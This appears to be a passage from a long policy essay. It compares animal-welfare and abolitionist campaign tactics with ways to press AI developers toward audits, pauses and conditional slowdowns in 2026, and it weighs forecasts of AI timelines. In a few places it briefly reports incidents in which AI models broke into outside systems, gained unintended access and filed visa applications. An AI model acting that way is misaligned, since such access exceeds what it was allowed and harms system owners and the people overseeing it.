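The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must also draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, and it describes the deadlines as firm. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is softer about the last deadline, saying that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet.

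Adding dates made the accord stricter, because outsiders can now see whether a company has missed a deadline. The egg pledges were easy to make partly because companies had nine or ten years to keep them. AI developers have four weeks for the accord's first three tasks, but a task that any company can finish in four weeks is unlikely to demand much. Hiring an auditor, for example, only requires signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the accord is still voluntary.

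### More checking, fewer promises to stop

Over three years the commitments have moved in two directions. The table compares each with what the same companies had promised before.

| Date | Commitment | Change | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House pledges | Starting point | Government |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Stricter | The company's own choice |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI's and Google's frameworks | Stricter | Rivals and government |
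| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Wider, and stricter on paper | Governments |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | Revised frameworks | Wider on dangers, looser on stopping | Rivals |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's version 3.0 | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting | Rivals and government inaction |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Stricter on auditing | Incidents and government |
| October 2026 | Incident-reporting directive | Stricter if enforceable | An incident |
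| November 2026 | Paris Call | Wider | Governments |
| December 2026 | Accord deadlines | Stricter on timing | Government |

The causes are partly a matter of judgement. Anthropic gives its competitors and the political climate as reasons for version 3.0, but a company would rather blame those than its own wish to grow. There is stronger evidence linking incidents to the later promises. The accord's wording about unintended access closely matches what the models had just done, and the directive came a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms.

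Campaigners hardly appear in the last column. They helped create the public worry that governments responded to, and The Midas Project and PauseAI embarrassed developers over missing documents. But no group won these promises by threatening a company until it signed, as The Humane League did to win its egg pledges. AI developers sell much of their product to businesses and governments, which may care less about a protest than a grocer's customers do.

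Two administrations with opposite views of regulation, several foreign governments and the companies themselves added promises for different reasons, without the shared plan that an escalation ladder requires. The promises about procedure still look like a ladder. In 2023 companies promised to test their models, by 2025 many had written down how, and in 2026 six of them agreed to let an auditor check. The promises about stopping went in the opposite order. One company made the most restrictive promise near the beginning, and it was largely gone before anyone from outside arrived to audit it.

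The procedural promises probably did not cause that retreat. Anthropic withdrew its commitment seven months before the accord, and the exceptions for competitors are even older. A simpler explanation is that closer competition gave companies more to lose by stopping, while the incidents made checking more attractive to those that wanted to reassure officials and customers. Both changes would have happened even if neither affected the other.

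The accord's auditors will assess whether a company's controls work. But if the company has not set a point at which it promises to stop, it can still release the model without breaking its word, even after an auditor reports that the controls are failing. The board committee could insist on a delay, but the accord doesn't specify when it should.

Malhotra and colleagues' experiments on industry-wide programmes suggest that the accord could also weaken support for a law. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. But senators were still discussing a law to block unsafe models in the month the companies signed, and auditors may produce evidence that helps the law's supporters. The colonial slave registers provided such evidence for British abolitionists, but governments kept those registers. The accord requires auditors to report to the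 company's board, and the six companies have not promised to publish the findings.

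## Sequences of demands proposed for AI developers

Some AI safety advocates want to copy the animal welfare campaigns by having a professional group pick one company, ask it for a specific change and increase the pressure until it agrees. They see a gap in their movement, which has researchers who advise companies politely and protesters who want development to stop, but few groups that pressure companies the way The Humane League does.

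### Whether animal campaign methods would work on AI companies

Campaigns can pressure AI developers even though these companies sell largely to other businesses. Sodexo and Aramark also sell to institutions, and they signed cage-free pledges early. A university that threatens to move its catering contract matters more to them than many annoyed diners, and a bank choosing an AI supplier has similar influence over a developer. Developers also compete hard for researchers, so a campaign that made people reluctant to work for a company might hurt it more than a boycott would.

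The cost of giving in is a bigger obstacle. A food company can look up the price of cage-free eggs and estimate the most it could lose. An AI company that holds back a model may believe it is risking its place in an enormously valuable industry, and campaigners would have to threaten an even larger loss. The race also helps campaigners a little if they are able to disrupt a company's work, because a company that values a few months' lead so highly will give up a lot to avoid a small disruption.

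AI campaigners have also lacked a precise standard to ask for. A group that demanded an outside audit in 2023 could not have said who should do it or what it should cover, and companies like vague promises. Chicken welfare campaigners had the same problem when they wanted slower-growing birds before researchers had established which breeds were healthiest, so they asked companies to promise to use whichever breeds a certifier later approved.

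AI campaigners could do the same if they had a certifier they trusted. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body in September 2026 that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July. Campaigners should be wary of a body that developers control, because growers helped write the first palm oil standard, which let them keep clearing damaged forest.

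Tyler Johnston, a former cage-free campaigner who later founded The Midas Project, raised a different worry in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*. A campaign group had quoted AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe in advertisements attacking one developer's safety policy. Johnston worried that a company attacked for publishing a weak policy might decide to publish none, and that executives might stop speaking openly about the dangers. He did not claim that the policy was adequate. He preferred the approach of Mercy For Animals, which publicly commended the restaurant chain Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare, even though the chain's suppliers probably still mistreated animals. Popeyes' competitors could see that they would get credit for moving first.

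Critics replied that people who think their product could kill everyone, and build it anyway, deserve public outrage. They also pointed to the radical flank effect, in which extreme groups make moderate ones seem more reasonable. Johnston answered that extreme demands may help a moderate reform, but attacks on the reform itself do not. In his experience, activists who called cage-free eggs a scam only strengthened the belief that the change was meaningless. This is one campaigner's impression, but it persuaded at least one critic.

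California has since removed part of Johnston's worry by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework whether or not campaigners attack it. Developers can still make their frameworks vaguer, so the incentive he described now affects how much they promise.

### The Midas Project's first campaigns

The Midas Project began in 2024 with two start-ups rather than the leading developers. It asked Cognition, which sells an AI programmer called Devin, to publish a policy for testing its products for dangerous abilities, as the largest developers had done. It made a very similar request to Magic, which was also building AI to write software.

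Magic published its *AGI Readiness Policy* that July. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Magic promised to halt development if its models exceeded a set score on coding tests before its tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. In March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and Cognition was not among them.

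The Midas Project got what it wanted from one of its first two targets. It may not have caused that win, because other developers were publishing similar policies at the time. A start-up also gives up little by promising to halt at a level it has not reached. The group's later work, such as the Seoul Tracker, has mostly held larger developers to promises they had already made.

A group that wants more from AI developers than documents has to decide what to ask for next. Advocates, legislators and the developers themselves have proposed enough measures to form four different plans.

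### From disclosure to a duty to halt

The most gradual plan begins with disclosure and then adds an outside audit. Next, outsiders judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Finally, the company accepts a duty to halt if a model has crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed principles for AI legislation in a similar order, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They start with risk assessments, then testing and auditing, then evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access. Next is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little human help. The last is pacing the whole frontier.

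The scores in this table are rough judgements, based partly on what happened to similar promises in other industries.

| Rung | Cost to the firm | Ease of checking | Ease of reversal | What it prepares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Low | High for whether a document exists, low for whether it is accurate | High: the firm publishes a new version | A written standard for auditors to use |
| Outside audit | Low to moderate | High for whether a contract exists, low for the quality of access | Fairly high: the firm lets the contract end | Experienced auditors and independent evidence |
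| Thresholds judged by outsiders | Moderate, and high if the judgement goes against the firm | High if the judges publish their decisions | Moderate: the firm must publicly reject its own judges | An agreed trigger for halting |
| Duty to halt | Very high | High for public releases, low for training inside the firm | High if voluntary, low if it is law | A restraint for rivals to match |

The best argument for this order is that each step provides something the next one needs. Auditors can't check a company against a standard that nobody has written down, and a company is unlikely to let outsiders judge its models until those outsiders have shown they can test them. The slave registers and the toxics inventory produced evidence that helped people argue for stricter rules.

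The plan is weakest at the step from the audit to the outside thresholds, where the cost rises sharply. Passing an audit does not make it cheaper to delay a model, just as giving chickens more space did not make slower-growing breeds cheaper. Most British supermarkets stopped at the space limit. AI developers could likewise stop at the audit and fairly say they had done something useful.

A further problem with the duty to halt is that a company can cancel a voluntary one as soon as it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did in February 2026. This demand therefore probably needs the backing of a law or an agreement among competitors, which the earlier demands would have to help create.

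### What to ask of an auditor

The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December. A company could meet that deadline by hiring a friendly firm, showing it some documents and sending its report to the board. Campaigners could turn this easy commitment into a demanding constraint by asking for three terms in the auditor's contract.

1. **Access.** The auditor may use any of the company's models, read internal documents and interview staff privately, starting at least 30 days before a release.
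2. **Publication.** The auditor publishes its own findings. The company may ask it to leave out details that would help an attacker, and the auditor states what kind of material it removed.
3. **Power to delay.** The company does not release a model until the auditor has finished. If the auditor finds a serious failure, the company waits until it has fixed the problem and the auditor has checked the repair.

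Companies have already accepted much of the first term in principle. Amodei has called for outside teams with "employee-like access", and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, argues that audits should cover not only the products a company sells but also the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes decisions about safety. A company can reasonably worry that every extra person with access makes theft more likely, so it could vet the auditors and have them work on its premises.

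The accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's board. The government might also set up a body to receive them. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that President Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. But customers and journalists could not use reports that only officials can read to compare companies.

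Delay is the term companies have most reason to resist. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and expects a new model to raise that by 10%. Waiting 30 days would cost it about $160 million in sales, and more if customers moved to a competitor. The auditor's fee would be small by comparison. A campaign that wins the audit could therefore still be far too weak to win the delay.

Without that power, auditors have little influence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Someone also has to require companies to fix what the testers find.

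A deadline can also weaken the power to delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory government testing before release. The testers could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if they did not finish in time, so the rule's effectiveness would depend on the agency's staffing. But a company would be foolish to give an auditor unlimited time. A compromise would be to start counting the time only when the auditor confirms that it has full access, and to allow one extension.

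If the company chooses its own auditor, an auditor that delays a profitable release may lose the next contract. A fixed term of several years would help, as would a list of auditors approved by someone else, such as the one California's new law provides for.

Campaigners could take these terms to the government as well as to the companies. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. Getting good terms into the first contracts would be easier than changing contracts after every company has copied a weak one.

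### Laggards first

Another plan is to bring the weakest developers up to the level of the best before asking the best for more. Campaigners would not have to invent a standard, because they could ask a company to do what its competitors already do. Criticism also seems to work fairly well here, at least when the demand is for a document, as it was in the dispute over Grok 4.

Raising the laggards' standards would also protect the leaders' promises, because the leaders' own policies contain exceptions that depend on what competitors do. OpenAI could not use its exception if every competitor had comparable safeguards.

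But while the laggards, Meta and xAI, were writing their first frameworks, the leaders, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, were adding exceptions to theirs, and Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause. Campaigners who had praised the leaders for being ahead would have had little basis for objecting. They could avoid this problem by praising the leaders only on the condition that they don't weaken their commitments while the others catch up.

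The leaders' standard is also low. The best framework that Stelling and colleagues graded scored 35%, so a campaign could bring every company up to that level and still leave most of the work undone. It is often hard to say which companies are the laggards. For example, Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the White House accord, while Google and Meta did the reverse.

### Promises that wait for rivals

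Many people in the industry say they would slow down if everyone else did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among American developers that they may soon need to slow down, but that no company can risk doing it alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two companies might both prefer a slower race, but each does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

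AI developers could use a conditional promise to accept a delay without giving the other signatories an advantage. A company might promise to hold every new frontier model for 60 days of outside testing, starting when four of the five largest developers have made the same promise. Signing would place almost no burden on the company at first. Once the fourth company signs, all four have to wait.

This plan would have a company start a safeguard when its rivals behave well, whereas the exceptions in today's frameworks release a company from a safeguard when its rivals behave badly.

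Legislators have asked for something similar. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. The signatories said the framework should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

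A conditional promise may never take effect. If every company has to sign, the least willing one has the veto that Poynton warned about in the palm oil talks. Requiring only four of five companies to sign removes that veto, unless the fifth is so far ahead that the others won't sign without it. Each rival added to the list of required signers makes the promise fairer but less likely to take effect. This would apply to Elon Musk's proposal that American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones test each other's models.

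The companies would also need legal protection, because an agreement to delay products could bring antitrust allegations like those the net-zero banks faced. They would need a way to detect cheating, since a company that secretly kept training would gain the most from everyone else's restraint. Good auditors could detect it, so campaigners might have to win the second step of the gradual plan before a conditional promise was worth much.

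### What could follow "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Its signatories, who numbered over 1,300 by early August, included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

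The AI workers who signed gave up very little. They asked the government, not their employers, to act, and they asked for tools rather than a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a means of slowing down if that ever became necessary. OpenAI had already gone about as far in June. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that it called for an international body that could slow frontier development. Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before.

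Other people used the endorsement to ask for more. Within a week, Gottheimer (2026) cited it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". On 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development, even if it meant somewhat less growth, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The statement may have contributed to their decision, but so may the incidents over the summer in which models broke into outside systems. Most of the same companies signed the White House accord 17 days later, but they did not promise to slow down when they signed it.

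Campaigners could now ask the companies to help build the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. A company could begin by assigning staff and computing power to the work and publishing the amounts.

A more demanding request would be a trial in which several companies stop their automated AI research for one week, on an agreed date, while outsiders check that they have stopped. Setting the length at a week would limit what the companies give up, and the trial would show whether anyone can verify a slowdown. If it worked, campaigners could ask for a conditional promise covering a longer slowdown. If it failed, the companies would at least know which verification tools were missing.

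Psychology offers modest support for this sequence. People tend to feel committed by a small first act if they do it freely and without payment, as the employees did when they signed. But most of them do not decide how their company uses its computers, and they commented in a personal capacity. Amodei has that authority, so he would be a sensible person to ask first.

### Opening with the hardest demand

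PauseAI and Team Human start by asking for the largest change. PauseAI campaigns for an international pause on building the most powerful AI. Team Human's single demand in *#TeamHuman* is to "slow down AI", and it wants countries to track advanced chips and set up an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers lead the movement. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, plans to deliver the movement's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

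Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argues for this approach in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks regulating AI too little would do vastly more harm than regulating it too much. A mistaken rule would often just slow development, and she sees little risk that people would then fail to restart it for a very long time. On this view, a campaigner who asks for less than she wants, for fear of going too far, is guarding against the smaller danger. Heyrick made a related argument to British abolitionists.

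Campaigners who start by demanding an audit may also be asking for less than most voters already support. Team Human cites a September poll in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people.

The difficulty comes when somebody offers a smaller concession. In the experiments on refused requests, the same person had to make the smaller request soon after the larger one was refused. Team Human asks governments for an international agreement, which no company can grant, so a company that accepts an auditor is not meeting a reduced version of its demand. A movement built around one demand may also find it hard to tell supporters that an audit law is worth having. PauseAI has managed to pursue a smaller demand as well, by organising the parliamentarians' letter about Google's late model card.

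Company leaders have also endorsed the hardest demand without accepting its constraints. Team Human points out that the heads of all four leading AI companies now publicly call for a slowdown. Their support makes the demand look respectable, but it also makes the companies harder to shame, because they can say they are waiting for governments. Campaigners would do better to ask each company to state in writing what it will do if the others agree to slow down.

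Large public campaigns also attract opposition. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders and political groups have promoted online attacks that describe warnings about AI as a paid influence campaign. Johnston runs a group on the opposing side of this dispute. Grace thinks involving the public is much less dangerous than many of her colleagues fear.

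### Guarding against lock-in

Campaigners can use the first agreement to guard partly against lock-in. The simplest protection is a review date, when the company and the campaigners meet to decide whether a promise is still strong enough. But a review can also weaken a promise, as Anthropic's revisions show. The agreement could therefore keep the existing terms in force if the review fails, and require the company to give 90 days' notice before loosening anything. The state disclosure laws require no such notice. The agreement could also apply any looser terms only to models that the company has not yet started training.

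If a company agrees in advance to requirements that tighten automatically, campaigners don't have to win the same argument twice. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, each giving more confidence in the findings than the one below. They recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. A company could agree to the first level for its next model and the second for the one after. Because this schedule is tied to models rather than years, the rules would tighten faster if development sped up.

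A developer should see the whole schedule of demands before it signs. If it agrees in advance to a stricter second step, it has less reason to feel tricked than the banks did when Race to Zero tightened its criteria. It may still leave when that step becomes due.

The agreement should also avoid describing a safeguard so exactly that companies invest in that version and resist a better one, as European farmers did with enriched cages. It could name an independent body to update the tests. Campaigners should not give up the right to support a law in return for a promise. The Humane Society did this when it suspended two ballot measures for a deal that failed in Congress.

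The last protection is for campaigners to announce their next demand on the day they win the current one. The London committee of 1787 did the opposite, and a long lull followed its victory. A stated next step also needs a date and someone outside the company to insist on it, since Anthropic did not define ASL-4 by the time it had promised.

A company that knows a harder demand is coming may refuse the easy one. Campaigners could reduce this risk by promising not to press the harder demand until a fixed date, provided the company keeps its first promise. The company would get some of the credit and relief from campaigning that Johnston thinks early movers deserve, and the campaigners would have a set date for returning with the harder demand.

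## Campaign cycles and the pace of AI

Tightening demands with every new model takes time, and earlier campaigns were slow. British abolitionists took 51 years to get from their first committee meeting to full emancipation. Some forecasters expect AI to match the best human experts in every field within four years, so AI campaigners could finish too late even if they make their demands in a good order.

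### How long earlier campaigns took

The table separates the time it took to win a promise from the time it took, or should have taken, to carry it out.

| Demand | Time to win the promise | Time to carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| End the British slave trade | 20 years (1787 to 1807) | 1 year (to 1808) |
| End slavery in British colonies | 10 years (1823 to 1833) | 5 years (to 1838) |
| Cage-free eggs in the United States | About 10 years, from the first campus campaigns to the large pledges of 2015 | 10 years allowed (to 2025), and many companies missed the deadline |
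| Better Chicken Commitment | 5 weeks for Aramark, the first target, in 2016 | Up to 10 years allowed (to 2026), and few companies have changed breeds |
| Palm oil without deforestation | 9 years, from the RSPO in 2004 to Wilmar's pledge in 2013 | 2 years allowed for suppliers (to 2015), with high compliance by 2018 to 2020 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | No campaign, since the company chose to make it in 2023 | Withdrawn after 2 years and 5 months |
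| Outside auditors for AI developers | 65 days, from the accord of 29 September 2026 to dated promises on 3 December | 28 days allowed for hiring them, none set for finishing an audit |

How fast a campaign looks depends partly on the starting date we choose. Wilmar's pledge came nine years after the founding of the RSPO, but less than four years after Greenpeace's Kit Kat advertisement. The AI promises look extremely fast if we count from September, but developers made their first White House pledges in July 2023, more than three years before they set a date for hiring auditors.

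The table also leaves out the time between demands. Sixteen of the abolitionists' 51 years passed between the ban on the slave trade and the campaign against slavery itself. The Humane League, by contrast, began campaigning for meat chickens less than two years after the first big catering companies promised to go fully cage-free. Campaigners have more control over this wait than over any other part of the cycle, so shortening it is probably the easiest way to save time.

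Some campaigners now win promises in weeks, but companies still need years to carry out those that require new barns or breeds. Stopping an activity is quicker. British merchants had to give up slave voyages within a year of the 1807 Act. A developer could stop training a model in a day, but might need years to build security that keeps out the most capable state hackers. So a halt may be the hardest AI demand to win but one of the fastest to carry out, although the developer could restart quickly.

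### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will overtake human experts differ by decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, or possibly as early as 2027. His main reason is AI's sudden success in mathematics. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence on well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check.

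Two weeks later, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discussed the same question in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). They disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep improving AI research without more chips or new data, fitting perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that such an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work is 2040.

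Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from Kokotajlo's group, expect in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that by some point in 2027 a company would rather rely only on AI systems for research than on the best human team working without AI. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but some campaigners are trying to slow it.

Most estimates made earlier in 2026 give later dates. In July, the central estimate on the forecasting platform Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May. The survey asked when most of its panel would agree that AI could outperform a highly skilled professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this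 before 2100. If it does happen, the median date was 2050.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that can replace human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
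| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | November 2030 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than skilled professionals at non-physical work | 80% before 2100 and, if so, median 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100 and, if so, median 2050 |

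*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual AI progress. It found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

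The spring survey's forecasts also became outdated quickly. The expert panel predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR measured a Claude model at 3.1 hours. In November, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

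The shortest forecasts are unstable too. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The group's November update relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one the group now infers had less than a 4% chance under even its most aggressive model. The group's members also want a pause, so they have some reason to stress urgency, just as Erdil's employer has some reason to play it down.

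Recent forecasting errors have mostly been in one direction, so the autumn forecasts deserve more weight than the spring survey. But the autumn forecasts still range from next year to 2040, so campaigners should not rely entirely on one date. Campaigners also cannot tell from the forecasts when campaigning would become pointless. Developers might still respond to pressure after AI overtakes their researchers, or a government might take over the negotiations well before then.

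### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a deadline changes the choice between an escalation ladder and a direct demand.

Suppose a ladder has three rungs. Each takes two years, and campaigners have a 60% chance of winning each one if they have won those below it. They have a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% chance of reaching the top, after six years. Suppose also that if they demand the top rung directly, they have a 10% chance of winning it after three years.

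The ladder is about twice as likely to succeed as the direct demand, but it takes twice as long, so campaigners could make the direct demand twice in the same six years. If the second attempt also had a 10% chance, whatever happened in the first, they would have a 19% chance of winning at least once. This is almost as good as the ladder, though a company that has already refused might find it easier to refuse again.

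Suppose the lock-in claim is right, and winning the first rung cuts the chance of winning each later one from 60% to 40%. The campaigners then reach the top only 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 9.6% of the time, slightly less often than with a single direct demand. Two direct attempts would be the better choice even if lock-in were much weaker and cut the later chances only to 56%.

A four-year limit rules out the top rung of either ladder, which takes until year six to reach. The direct demand still has a 10% chance of success, with a year left to carry out the promise. But suppose the top rung is worth 100 points, the first two rungs together 30, and the first alone 10.

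| | Ladder without lock-in | Ladder with lock-in | One direct demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the top, no time limit | 21.6% | 9.6% | 10% |
| Average points, no time limit | 28.3 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Chance of the top within four years | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Average points within four years | 13.2 | 10.8 | 10 |

With the four-year limit, the ladder without lock-in has a 24% chance of stopping at one rung and a 36% chance of reaching two, which gives 0.24 × 10 + 0.36 × 30 = 13.2 points. Even with lock-in, the ladder does slightly better than the direct demand. The ladders' advantage depends on what the lower rungs are worth. If they are worth half as much, the ladder scores 6.6 points without lock-in and 5.4 with it, and the direct demand does much better than either.

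People who disagree about the order of demands may disagree because they have different views on whether an audit is useful when no company has promised to stop. Someone who thinks audits catch dangerous flaws that companies then fix should favour starting with smaller demands and escalating, even if time is short. But if they think only a halt would prevent a catastrophe, they should see almost no value in the smaller demands and campaign for a halt from the start.

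Nobody knows how much time campaigners really have. If only the top rung matters and there is no lock-in, the ladder beats a single direct demand when campaigners who still have time after three years have at least a 46% chance of still having it after six. This threshold is the direct demand's 10% chance of success divided by the ladder's 21.6%. Erdil's median of 2040 suggests that they would probably have the time, while Kokotajlo's forecast suggests that they would not.

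### Ways to go faster

Campaigners who want to keep the ladder of escalating demands can reply that AI demands need not take two years each. They have far fewer companies to persuade than the egg campaigners, who won pledges from over 2,700. The accord and its December dates each came out of a single meeting. Campaigners cannot summon chief executives as a president can, but they can approach every important developer in the same week. With so few companies, though, each refusal matters more. If one egg buyer in a thousand refuses, the campaign is barely affected, but a refusal by a single leading AI developer can make all its competitors unwilling to wait.

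Developers also release models much more often than farmers rebuild barns. An egg producer that has just bought cages wants to use them for many years, whereas a developer can apply a new testing rule to its next model within months. But frequent releases give a company more chances to weaken its rules, as Anthropic did with its security standard in 2025. Tests also go out of date faster, so campaigners may have to win the same safeguard repeatedly.

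Incidents can speed up bargaining even more. The order to report incidents came a day after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, and Gold traces the order to those applications. The same month, OpenAI stopped training frontier models on the live internet, citing "significant risks", according to news coverage collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Egg campaigners rarely saw a company change so much without years of notice.

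Campaigners can't choose when an incident happens, and the demand for action may fade quickly afterward, but they can prepare by writing the terms they want in advance. Rugaber and colleagues report that when the companies signed the accord, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". A group with a finished audit contract would have had an advantage at that point. Incidents also tend to produce rules against whatever caused them. The summer's break-ins led to promises about controls and auditors, which may do little to stop a model from helping someone design a weapon.

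The remaining reply is to pursue several demands at once. If the three rungs in the example did not depend on one another, campaigners could work on them all together and have the same 21.6% chance of winning all three in two years instead of six. But they would have to divide their staff and the public's attention. If that cut the chance of winning each demand from 60% to 45%, the chance of winning all three would fall to about 9%.

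Some demands also depend on others. An auditor can inspect a company's models before anyone has agreed on a danger threshold, but outsiders cannot enforce a threshold until somebody has tested the models. Campaigners could stagger such demands instead. If they started a new two-year rung every year, the third would end in year four, just within the limit. But they would have to start asking for outside thresholds before they knew whether they had won the audit.

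Putting several demands in one pledge is less promising. Many British companies that signed the Better Chicken Commitment, which did this, gave chickens more space but kept fast-growing breeds. A combined AI agreement would need to make the easy parts conditional on the hard one. For example, a campaign could refuse to praise a company for hiring an auditor until the company had also agreed to wait for the auditor's findings before a release.

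Winning a temporary slowdown early would also give campaigners more time for everything else. In the example, a slowdown that extended the limit from four years to six would again leave enough time to reach the top of the ladder. This is a good reason to seek a short pause before the audit system is complete, even though a pause costs companies more than most of the other demands.

### Why waiting raises the price

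All these replies assume that the later demands get no harder while campaigners work on the earlier ones. But as AI becomes more valuable, a company gives up more by holding back a model. The hypothetical developer that would lose about $160 million in sales from a 30-day delay would lose about $490 million if its revenue tripled. A campaign that can threaten the company with $200 million in losses could win the delay now, but not once revenue had tripled.

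A pause also gives up more progress when research is faster. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, a 30-day research pause now gives up as much progress as a 60-day pause would have before. A company that fears losing its lead will care about the lost progress as well as the lost sales.

Campaigners may also lose the influence they get from developers' need for skilled researchers. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If AI takes over most of that work, a threat to resign will matter much less. Employees who want their company to accept a difficult constraint therefore probably have a better chance if they ask soon.

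Pressure for restraint could grow as well. More capable models may cause worse incidents, and voters who ignored an abstract danger may respond to actual harm. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel introduces the discussion with the argument that if developers paused now, people "still won't understand what's at stake". Greater public understanding could make the hardest demands easier to win later. But nobody can be sure that public concern will grow faster than the value of AI, and a campaign that waits for a serious incident has to hope that people can recover from it.

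Egg and chicken campaigners could reasonably leave the expensive demand until later, because slower-growing chickens would not triple in cost while they waited. In AI, making cheap demands first may be the wrong order when the cost of a demand rises quickly. Campaigners should ask early for the power to delay a release, while a delay is still relatively cheap. They should ask for better reporting at the same time or afterwards, since its cost grows much more slowly.

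An early promise can still fail when it becomes expensive, as Anthropic's did, so campaigners would need to put the delay into a law or a contract that the company cannot change alone. They might not lose much time by trying. California's governor vetoed the demanding SB 1047 in 2024, but the state still enacted a disclosure law a year later.
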